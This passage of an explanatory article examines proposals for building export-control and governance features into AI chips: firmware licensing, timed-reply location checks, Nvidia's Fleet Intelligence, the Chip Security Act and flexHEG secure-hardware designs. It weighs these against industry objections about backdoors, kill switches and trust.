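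Petrie therefore presents firmware as a first stage. More secure hardware could follow with new chips in 2 to 4 years, and both versions could use the same licence format, so regulators would not have to change how they approve customers. Starting early would give regulators practice at issuing licences and would show how often honest customers have problems. Designers could then correct those problems before committing the hardware version to silicon. This is a strong argument for starting with firmware, because it holds even if the firmware version eventually proves easy to defeat.

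### Locating a chip with a timed reply

A location check needs little from the chip beyond a protected key and a prompt reply. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Petrie says Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the necessary key. Developers have also demonstrated the method on H100 chips. GPS is less suitable because its signals don't reach well into data centres and are easy to fake.

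Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres per second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this lowers the limit on the chip's distance from 1,500 kilometres to

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be on the mainland. The reply could take nearly twice as long and still rule China out. This calculation assumes fibre all the way. A radio link through the air would be faster, but even the resulting 1,500-kilometre limit excludes China.

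An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A delay makes the chip seem further away, so it can't help a chip in China pass for one in Singapore. But it can make a chip that is where it should be look suspicious, because every extra millisecond spent on an indirect route or on producing the signature adds 100 kilometres to the limit on how far away the chip could be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls.

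Precision matters more near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.5 milliseconds. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from a group that supports location checks, gives an accuracy of about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. That would require a total delay of about 0.8 milliseconds, which is plausible only with a nearby server and a very fast reply from the chip.

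The method also relies on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could answer the challenges from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

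Another gap is that chips cannot reply while boxed, so timed replies reveal little during shipping and storage, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Smugglers often act then, by re-exporting chips through a company in a third country. The check would not show where the chips went, but it could show that they had never come online at the approved data centre, which would be a good reason to send an inspector. Avellar recommends using timed replies for initial detection, and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

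### The price of a location check

IAPS estimates that a software-only system with a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer reports a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The number of servers explains only part of the difference. At $25,000 each, 40 servers would cost $1 million in one year, so the smaller estimate must also be based on cheaper servers. A dense network costs more but gives tighter limits on distance, which would help in places like Hanoi. Renting capacity might reduce the cost, since the H100 demonstration used Google's existing cloud servers.

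Even $12.5 million is small beside the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the 2027 fiscal year for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the cost of different ways to locate chips. It found that timed replies were cheaper than inspections of data centres or formal declarations by companies, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review.

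Avellar considers inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and remote video inspections easier to fake. Timed replies scale much better, because checking another 10,000 chips adds little to a server's workload. But Avellar notes that these methods only detect violations, so BIS would still have to investigate and enforce the rules.

Estimates of how soon a location check could be ready are close to Petrie's estimate for licensing. Transformer cites an IAPS figure of as little as six months, and Avellar lists timed replies among the measures possible in about a year.

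### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025, Nvidia described software that lets customers monitor large numbers of its data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that the software could show where the chips were, but that using it was optional. The software, later called Fleet Intelligence, collects measurements from each machine and displays them on a central dashboard. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Nvidia said the system was read-only, with no kill switch and no way to change a chip's settings.

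Fleet Intelligence is only partly a feature of the chip. Nvidia says that a small program on the host computer collects the data and that a separate service confirms cryptographically that each chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. The host program is in the outermost layer, which the owner controls. The cryptographic confirmation relies on the chip itself, so it is harder to fake. Fleet Intelligence offers this confirmation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

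On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI to use the software, so that it could verify the chips' identities and locations for government audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the software assesses location using communication delays and data from the servers.

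This is good evidence that software can add location checks to large numbers of chips already in use, but weaker evidence that the checks will catch smugglers. The requirement covers companies that remain Nvidia's customers, and a smuggler running a hidden data centre would not sign up. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed penalties for customers who fail to comply.

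### The Chip Security Act

U.S. legislators have been working to require security mechanisms on advanced chips since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate on 8 May 2025. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on these chips before export. It defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which left the choice of layer open. It also asked officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips function, and it had no clause on kill switches.

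A later version appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. It keeps the four-part definition and adds examples, including periodic audits at the approved site, declarations by a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and timed replies to a server through "secure software- or firmware-enabled mechanisms". Commerce may also accept other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted a chip.

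The June text gives Commerce a year and calls for techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. A firmware location check could plausibly meet that deadline, but a feature that needs new silicon could not. The text also says that it does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware. Stronger mechanisms might come later, because the first review of possible enhancements is due within two years and Commerce could require new ones up to two years after completing it. That would allow up to four years, which is enough time for new hardware by CNAS's estimates.

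The clause on kill switches says that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting what a chip can do based on its location). This only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function is also missing from the June text.

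Firmware could reach chips that are already abroad, but the Act as drafted would not clearly cover those that stay with the same owner, because its main requirement applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Companies might also comply without putting anything in the chip, since audits and declarations count as mechanisms. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections give owners time to hide evidence. Timed replies are less exposed to this problem because a server can send a challenge at any moment.

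The main trade association for American chipmakers called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the Act, says that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said the representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia's new requirement for cloud providers makes his account more believable.

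The Act was close to passing on 4 December 2026, when Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the final defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, had signed off. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

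### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Chip Security Act would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them stop it. Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he was preparing a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper export licence (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The Act takes up only the tracking. Foster now plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting.

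This is close to Petrie's scheme, in which a chip checks for a valid licence each time it starts. The published descriptions of Foster's bill don't settle whether the check would be in firmware or silicon. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster proposed "location-proving circuitry" and a collaborative system for licensing chips. Firmware would be the faster way to start, if Petrie's estimates are right.

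Mistakes would also be more serious with an operating licence. If a location check fails by accident, an official may have to make a phone call or visit a data centre, whereas an accidental licence failure stops the customer's chips from working. The ability to send out a correction therefore matters more for Foster's plan than for the Chip Security Act, but so does resistance to owners who want to remove the check.

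## The case for a small fixed core that runs updatable rules

Several researchers hope to make governance features both easy to correct and hard to remove by splitting each feature into two parts. A small part, fixed at manufacture, checks who signed each set of rules and stops the chip if the rules are out of date. The rules are software that the signers can rewrite as often as they like.

In January 2024, CNAS proposed a version of this in which governments could send out changes to export regulations as software updates, backed by secure hardware on the chip. That hardware is the security module, which blocks the chip if its firmware or licence is out of date. CNAS wanted one on every high-performance data-centre chip and pointed out that nobody would have to use it immediately, so the slow work on hardware can start first and officials can settle the rules later.

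Existing chips may not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access, so CNAS suggested making chips tamper-evident before trying to make them tamper-proof. Inspectors could then at least see signs of an attack. CNAS also wanted a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current chips.

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple conceived a more ambitious design called flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) sets out two main requirements. First, nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by expert physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Second, decision-makers should be able to change the rules as freely as possible without changing the hardware. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, then commissioned a three-part report, published in April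 2025.

### The parts of a flexHEG device

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two main components. One is the guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and part of the chip's internal state. It can encrypt outgoing data and sign statements about the chip's work. It can also block a computation that a rule in its firmware forbids.

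The other component is the secure enclosure, a sealed container around the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Sensors detect attempts to open it. One common type measures the electrical resistance of a mesh of fine conductors embedded in the walls, which changes if anything breaks the mesh. A battery can keep the sensors running when the power is off.

If the sensors detect an attack, the tamper response erases the device's secrets, including the key that signs its statements. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, anyone who gained control of the updates might be able to destroy chips around the world. The signers can still block a chip by withholding updates, but a blocked chip works again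 once a valid update arrives.

An attacker might try to disable the tamper response by cutting its power. The 2024 memo suggests a circuit that needs power to hold back a small destructive charge, so that a power loss would set off the charge. This would defeat the attack, but a flat battery could then destroy an honest customer's chip.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) favors placing a flexHEG component, called an interlock, directly on the path that data takes into and out of the AI chip. Everything the chip receives has to pass through the interlock, whereas an attacker might feed false readings to a device that only monitors from the side. The guarantee processor can then treat the AI chip as a black box, so it needs less adaptation for each new type of chip and the chipmaker can disclose less about its design.

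The closer the interlock is to the chip's arithmetic circuits, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips over NVLink, and 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations, and the chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Protecting the NVLink traffic would therefore take

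900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4% of the chip's computing power.

The same calculation gives about 11% for the memory traffic and 0.5% for the wider network. Dedicated encryption circuits might lower these percentages, but the figures help explain why the network connection is an attractive place for an interlock.

### Counting the operations behind a model

General-purpose rules could, for example, help enforce a limit on the total computation used to train a model. A simple usage meter counts the work of one chip, but a large training run uses thousands, and adding up their counts can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, even though the two chips did only 3,000 operations.

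Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a list with a separate operation count for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. The interlock attaches the whole list to anything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip on both. In the example, A's list ends up with 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips normally exchange.

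A developer might try to restart the count by saving a partly trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. The rule could prevent this by making unexplained data wait before it enters the cluster. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a wait of three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30.)

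Another way around the limit is to train several smaller models separately and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable, and suggest lowering the limits to compensate. With flexHEG, an update could change the limit, the wait or the method of counting. A new workaround could make a hardwired rule useless until the next generation of chips.

### Rules that expire

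To stop owners from ignoring new rules, Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor block the AI chip unless the owner regularly installs new firmware, for example every three months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes writing the expiry period into each release. The earliest releases might last a month, so that corrections reach every chip quickly. Later ones could last longer, and the signers could shorten the period again if AI began to change faster.

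Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme in which each licence specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may run. The chip stops if the licence expires or its firmware is too old. An offline data centre could receive licences through a data diode, a link whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

The chip needs a reliable clock to detect when its allotted time has run out. It could instead count its working cycles, but an owner could then leave chips idle and save their remaining time for later.

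The expiry period determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. If firmware lasts three months, an owner who has just installed the current release can ignore a new rule for three months. The signers can't suddenly shorten the period, because the shorter period also arrives in an update. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, wanted to change policies much faster, perhaps every 10 minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency. But if chips needed every update to keep running, a short break in communications could stop a data centre.

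Governments could instead ask owners to prove which firmware they are running and penalise those running outdated versions. Aarne and Petrie see a problem with this whether or not the chips have rollback protection. If they lack it, an owner could install the new release, prove it is running, and then go back to the old one. Rollback protection would prevent this, but a state could then delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs and could no longer go back.

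Forced renewal also risks locking down every chip if the signers fail to agree on the next release. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, several states must approve a new release, but a smaller number of them can extend the current one.

### Which parts stay fixed

The physical protection has to be in place from the start, but nearly all of the policy can change later. The division below is based on what each part has to do.

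| Part | Fixed or updatable | What an error could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure and its sensors | Fixed | A break-in that nobody notices, or a false alarm |
| Tamper response | Fixed, and beyond the reach of updates | A chip destroyed by mistake, or one that survives tampering |
| Circuits of the guarantee processor, including its clock and encryption hardware | Mostly fixed | A fault that may require new hardware |
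| Code that checks the first updatable firmware | Fixed | A chip that accepts forged firmware or rejects genuine firmware |
| List of approved signers | Set during assembly, then updatable | A bad list, which the remaining valid signers may be able to correct |
| Expiry period | Updatable | Rules that arrive late, or chips that stop too often |
| Rules and numerical limits | Updatable | A wrong decision about a workload, until the next release |
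| Basic rights that remain after the rules expire | Fixed in practice | A loophole that owners can keep |

The guarantee processor's circuits are only "mostly" fixed because Petrie and Aarne suggest putting some of its logic in an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They mainly want to make the processor easier to trust. Outsiders could inspect the published arrangement, and an FPGA's regular structure might make hidden alterations easier to find. An FPGA could also make some hardware faults repairable, but the mechanism that loads new arrangements would need protection.

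Encryption hardware is harder to change. Dalrymple advises designers to include the best available accelerator for quantum-resistant cryptography, because the chip may need it during its working life.

Petrie and Aarne would also require different levels of approval for different changes. Replacing all of the firmware might need a large majority of the signers, while changing a number within an agreed range might need fewer. This would let officials adjust a threshold quickly without making everything else as easy to change.

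### Protecting owners from the rules

Dalrymple wants the device to give guarantees to both its owner and the authority. The owner should be able to trust that the device will never help anyone secretly read or alter the owner's data, even after firmware updates. The authority should be able to reliably prevent certain computations whatever the owner does, but only through openly disclosed policies, so that nobody can secretly shut down an owner's work. The device's core functions should also work offline or behind a data diode, which stops it from sending data out.

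The guarantee about later firmware is especially difficult because it requires a fixed layer that checks each new set of rules and rejects any that would break the guarantee, for instance by forcing the chip to report to an authority. Dalrymple said in February 2025 that updates should be able to rule out certain future policies permanently. Two months later, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that such restrictions were most likely not feasible in early versions. Designers would need a precise definition of a backdoor and would have to get the fixed layer right the first time. The group also doubted that the people with power over the rules would agree to limit that power.

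A simpler protection is a baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. When its firmware or licence expires, the chip falls back to this ruleset and continues to allow certain kinds of work instead of stopping completely.

One baseline rule would allow any computation in a sufficiently small cluster. The guarantee processors would check how many chips are connected and how fast the cluster's outside connections are, since an owner could otherwise join many small clusters into a large one. The maximum size could match what a malicious group could build from consumer chips anyway, because a tighter limit would burden ordinary users and do little to stop such a group.

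Another would protect irrevocably allowed workloads. An authority would sign a specific computation, such as running a particular AI model with particular safeguards, and flexHEG devices would always accept it, even in larger clusters. If the authorities signed most popular models, a company that only runs those models for its customers might never need an operating licence, though developers of new models still would.

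These rights protect owners because nobody can take them away, but that also makes mistakes permanent. A model might turn out to be dangerous years after an authority approved it. Owners who benefit from a loophole in the baseline can refuse the correction. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to say how much work the baseline should allow. The authority can govern very little if the baseline is too generous, and owners have hardly any protection if it is too strict.

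The alternative is to give up forced updates, which Petrie and colleagues think is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea. The device would only verify claims about its use, and the owner would decide whether to make them. An owner could also make a binding commitment to follow rules that even the owner cannot cancel before a fixed date. But if updates are voluntary, security flaws can remain on chips for years. Designers of early flexHEGs must therefore choose between forcing repairs, which requires owners to trust the signers, and protecting owners from the signers, which leaves some chips unrepaired.

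For agreements between rival states, Aarne and Petrie lean towards verification. If one state secretly learned to disable the rules on its own chips, it could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Under an agreement based only on verification, the rival could respond as soon as it detected a violation.

### Ways to build it

Designers can put flexHEG into the AI chip itself, add it to finished chips or rely on hardware that is already there. Petrie and Aarne compare these options in detail.

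| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the AI chip or its circuit board | Best access to data and strongest physical protection | Needs the chipmaker's help and cannot reach existing chips |
| Separate component added later | Works with chips that already exist | Easier for an attacker to disconnect |
| Modified or replaced network card | Already sits on the path between machines | Must keep up with very fast traffic |
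| Firmware on existing processors | Quick to deploy and needs no new processor | Relies on whatever security the chip already has |

For the built-in version, Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs and, using an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for leading AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work.

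They consider the network card the most promising component for an outside group to modify. It connects a machine to the rest of the data centre, and Amazon already uses its own cards as a security boundary. The card can inspect traffic between machines directly. It can also read the AI chip's memory, but a skilled attacker might falsify those readings because they pass through other components first.

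The firmware option could use processors inside the AI chip. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each of its GPUs. Signals that stay within the chip are difficult to alter, but Nvidia would have to sign the firmware, and outside auditors might struggle to confirm what a proprietary chip was doing.

Every option, including firmware, needs physical protection against skilled attackers, but sealed enclosures are hard to use in data centres. A Blackwell chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed walls. The chips also need repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in each enclosure, so that nobody has to open it after the first failure. They think states could probably break into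 even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

The 2024 memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. In their April 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses detailed measurements of power consumption. These measurements are hard to fake without altering the hardware and can help identify the type of work a chip is doing, but they are only one of the inputs a full guarantee processor would use.

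The same report estimates that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. Its estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. If combining them went smoothly, deployment could follow in 2 to 4 years. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, so even a fully funded project that began in April 2025 would have had to meet the most optimistic estimate.

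### How small the core can be

The main argument for a small core is that simple code has fewer places for mistakes. Petrie and Aarne's sketch of the update check is about twenty lines long. It computes the firmware's fingerprint, counts valid signatures from different approved signers, and accepts the update if there are enough of them. The sketch relies on other code for the cryptography, but reviewers could still examine the whole check very closely.

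Designers might be able to prove a small fixed core correct through formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Dalrymple cites a 2013–2017 project by DARPA, the American military research agency, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. He is less sure that designers can secure hardware against physical attacks.

A proof is useful only if the specification is right. Specifying that a chip should accept firmware only with enough valid signatures is easy, but specifying which computations are dangerous is much harder. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for flaws in a computer system. The chip cannot detect whether its user wants to repair those flaws or exploit them.

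Another obstacle is Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can always determine how a program will behave by examining its code. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, which mostly consist of a limited set of simple operations. They prefer to record the operations a chip performs rather than predict them. That makes the problem easier, but someone still has to decide which patterns of operations to forbid.

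The compromise puts most of this difficulty in software, where an update can correct a bad rule. This is its biggest advantage over a hardwired rule of similar complexity. But software that can express many rules needs capable hardware. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the total. They also want fast encryption, a secure clock, a random number generator and enough storage for months of records. A core like this is small compared with an AI chip but far larger than a circuit that only checks a licence.

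Redundancy could help with faults in the core. Petrie and Aarne suggest using guarantee processors from three manufacturers and following the majority, so that one faulty processor could not control the result. With only two, the device could detect a disagreement but not identify which processor was wrong. Aarne and Petrie describe a version in which two processors come from rival groups of states and the device locks if they disagree. This protects each side from the other's backdoors, but a fault in either processor can stop the chip.

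Forced renewal makes some faults in the core much more serious. With ordinary firmware, a chip that wrongly rejects a genuine update can usually keep running the old version. A flexHEG chip with the same fault would stop when its current firmware expired, and no update could repair it because the chip would reject that update too. If firmware expired after three months, a fault shared by every chip of one design could disable them all within that time. A baseline ruleset would let them continue limited work, which is a good reason to include one even though its loopholes would be permanent.

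Manufacturers should catch most such faults before sale, because they can install hundreds of updates on test chips. They are most likely to miss faults that appear only after long use. For example, if a clock's counter ran out of digits after six years, the chip could pass all its ordinary update tests and still fail in service.

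## The case for keeping such controls out of chips

A clock fault could shut down a flexHEG chip only because the design makes the chip stop when its rules expire. Opponents of governance features would leave out any such mechanism, whether in silicon or in firmware. Some argue that an attacker can also use a control that serves someone other than the chip's owner. Others worry that foreign customers may avoid chips they think the US government controls. A third argument is that governance features may be unnecessary because simpler measures might do the same job. These arguments often appear together, but they need different evidence, and rebutting one may not rebut the others.

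### A control that an attacker could use

Nvidia made the security argument in an August 2025 post on its website, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." A backdoor is a deliberate way around a system's protections. Nvidia argues that building one into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," because anyone who learned to use it would have the same power as the officials it was meant for.

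Nvidia's main technical objection is to single points of failure. Security engineers normally layer several safeguards so that one flaw cannot compromise or shut down a whole system. A kill switch is a single mechanism that can stop every chip containing it. If a data centre has 10,000 chips and ordinary faults disable 1% of them each year, it replaces about 100 chips a year from its spares. If there is also a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over the licensing system and stops all 10,000, the average loss from attacks is also 100 chips a year, but no stock of spares would cover the loss of every chip at once.

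The company adds that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a sudden stop could be dangerous. Most governance proposals cover only advanced data-centre chips, so they would not affect most of those machines. A hospital might still, however, depend on a service that runs in a data centre.

Nvidia's statement is mainly about switches that work remotely "without user knowledge and consent". The designs from Petrie and Dalrymple are not secret, and Petrie's off-switch doesn't respond to a remote command. But telling owners about a control doesn't give them a choice about it. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and most drivers would object even if the dealer told them.

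The argument is weaker against features that only report information, such as a chip's location. An attacker who took over a location check could learn where chips are or make them appear to be somewhere else, but could not stop them from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a software update could add a location check to the attestation that modern chips already perform, without creating new hardware vulnerabilities. The claim about hardware is plausible, but the update could contain mistakes, and a database showing where the world's most valuable chips are would attract thieves and spies.

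### China's inquiry into the H20

At the end of July 2025, shortly before Nvidia published its statement, Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20, a chip it had designed for China to stay within US export limits. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators cited unnamed American AI experts who supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulators also mentioned US lawmakers' call for tracking on advanced chips sold abroad. Nvidia denied that its products contained backdoors.

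A secret remote switch would have limited use in the places Beijing cares about most. In a reader comment under Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), David Leppik pointed out that a Chinese server farm could block remote connections. The switch would then either do nothing or disable the chip. If the chip stopped whenever it lost contact, customers would notice as soon as they disconnected it, so the switch would be hard to keep secret.

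Still, the inquiry began when the Chip Security Act was only a bill, which shows that suspicion can start before any law requires a governance feature. American officials did little to ease it. Days after the summons, a senior official spoke of discussions about "the types of software or physical changes you could make" to track chips better, as Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported. When Nvidia developed its own location software later that year, The Decoder noted that this software was also causing suspicion in Beijing.

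Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero by August 2026, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. This is weak evidence that the backdoor accusation drove buyers away. The United States had restricted those sales for years, and China has been promoting its own chipmakers, so sales might have collapsed even without an inquiry.

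### Whether other customers would leave

The trade argument now depends mainly on customers outside China, because so little Chinese revenue is left to lose. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that premature controls on chips could undercut the US government's effort to promote American technology as trusted. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a commentary in an Indian technology magazine, accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but objects to a government mandate, which it says would create the impression that Washington controls American AI products.

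An impression can be enough to lose a sale, but only if the customer can buy from someone else. Few companies make the most capable AI chips, and a US law would apply to all the American ones. A foreign buyer who wanted to avoid the mandate would probably have to accept a slower chip or wait for a foreign competitor to catch up. The trade argument would therefore probably grow stronger if Chinese chips improve.

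Some companies expect the opposite effect. In June 2026, six firms that track international shipments of sensitive technology told congressional leaders that the Act would make American chipmakers more competitive, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). They may hope to sell tracking services themselves, but there is a reasonable argument for their view. Officials who cannot tell where chips end up may restrict sales to a whole region. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would limit shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. In July, Nvidia had warned that this proposal could have "a material impact on our business", The Standard reports. If reliable location checks persuaded officials to relax such limits, the checks could increase chipmakers' sales overall.

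### The chipmakers' objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, argued against the Chip Security Act on 3 March 2026. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, says the members oppose the illegal diversion of chips but cannot support blanket mandates for untested "on-chip mechanisms". He argues that rushing to require complex and costly features could undermine trust in American chips around the world.

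Location checks have been only partly tested. Timed replies work on H100 chips, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has given the method some use at scale, but only on chips whose owners agreed to run the software. Nobody has published a comparable trial against owners who were trying to deceive the server, which is the test that matters most for smuggling.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American policy group that opposes the Act, says owners can easily fake a chip's location when the machine reports its own position or when the position is inferred from how the machine is connected to the network. This is a fair warning about Fleet Intelligence, which also uses data from the servers, but it applies less to timed replies, which an owner can delay but not speed up. Some data centres pose a harder problem because they have no internet connection. Their owners could carry licences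 in by hand, but a distant server cannot time a reply from a chip it cannot reach.

### What does the hardware add?

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, argues that anyone proposing a hardware mechanism must show what it adds over software or firmware alone. Showing that a licence check built into silicon would work is not enough, because a firmware check might work nearly as well and be ready years earlier.

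Whether governance controls should be hardwired depends largely on how much it costs to defeat them in firmware. The secret project Petrie has in mind could spend $100,000 on each of its 10,000 chips. If removing a firmware check cost $1,000 per chip, the project would spend $10 million, or 1% of its budget, and the check would do little to deter it. If removal cost $50,000 per chip, it would take half the budget. These removal costs are illustrative, and a convincing case for silicon would need measurements from attempts to remove firmware checks on real chips.

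Someone who accepts Heim's demand could still sensibly favour a firmware location check. To reject that too, an opponent has to ask what the check adds to measures outside the chip, such as inspections and resale controls. A reasonable answer is that timing chips' replies can cover far more chips than inspectors can visit.

On-chip controls do not address remote access. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying chips, as The Standard describes. A location check would show that the chips were in an approved country, and a usage meter would count the work but not identify the customer. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals directly. The data centre's operator already knows who is paying, so regulating operators looks more promising here than building a control into the chip.

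The scale of the smuggling is also disputed. In early October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had, according to Infobae. That is hard to accept given the estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in two years. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). His concession doesn't establish how much of that smuggling a chip feature would stop.

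### Chips already obey their makers

Supporters of governance features reply that buyers already accept chips they do not fully control. According to Nvidia, its data-centre chips run only firmware it has signed, so a future release could in principle slow or stop them.

CNAS (2024) gives examples from other products. Apple's iPhones use hardware to block unauthorised apps, Google remotely verifies that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's computer. The Google example is the least relevant because Google is checking its own machines, while the other two can restrict what people do with devices they own. But a government doesn't set the rule in either of those cases, and a foreign customer may care more about who sets the rule than about the technology.

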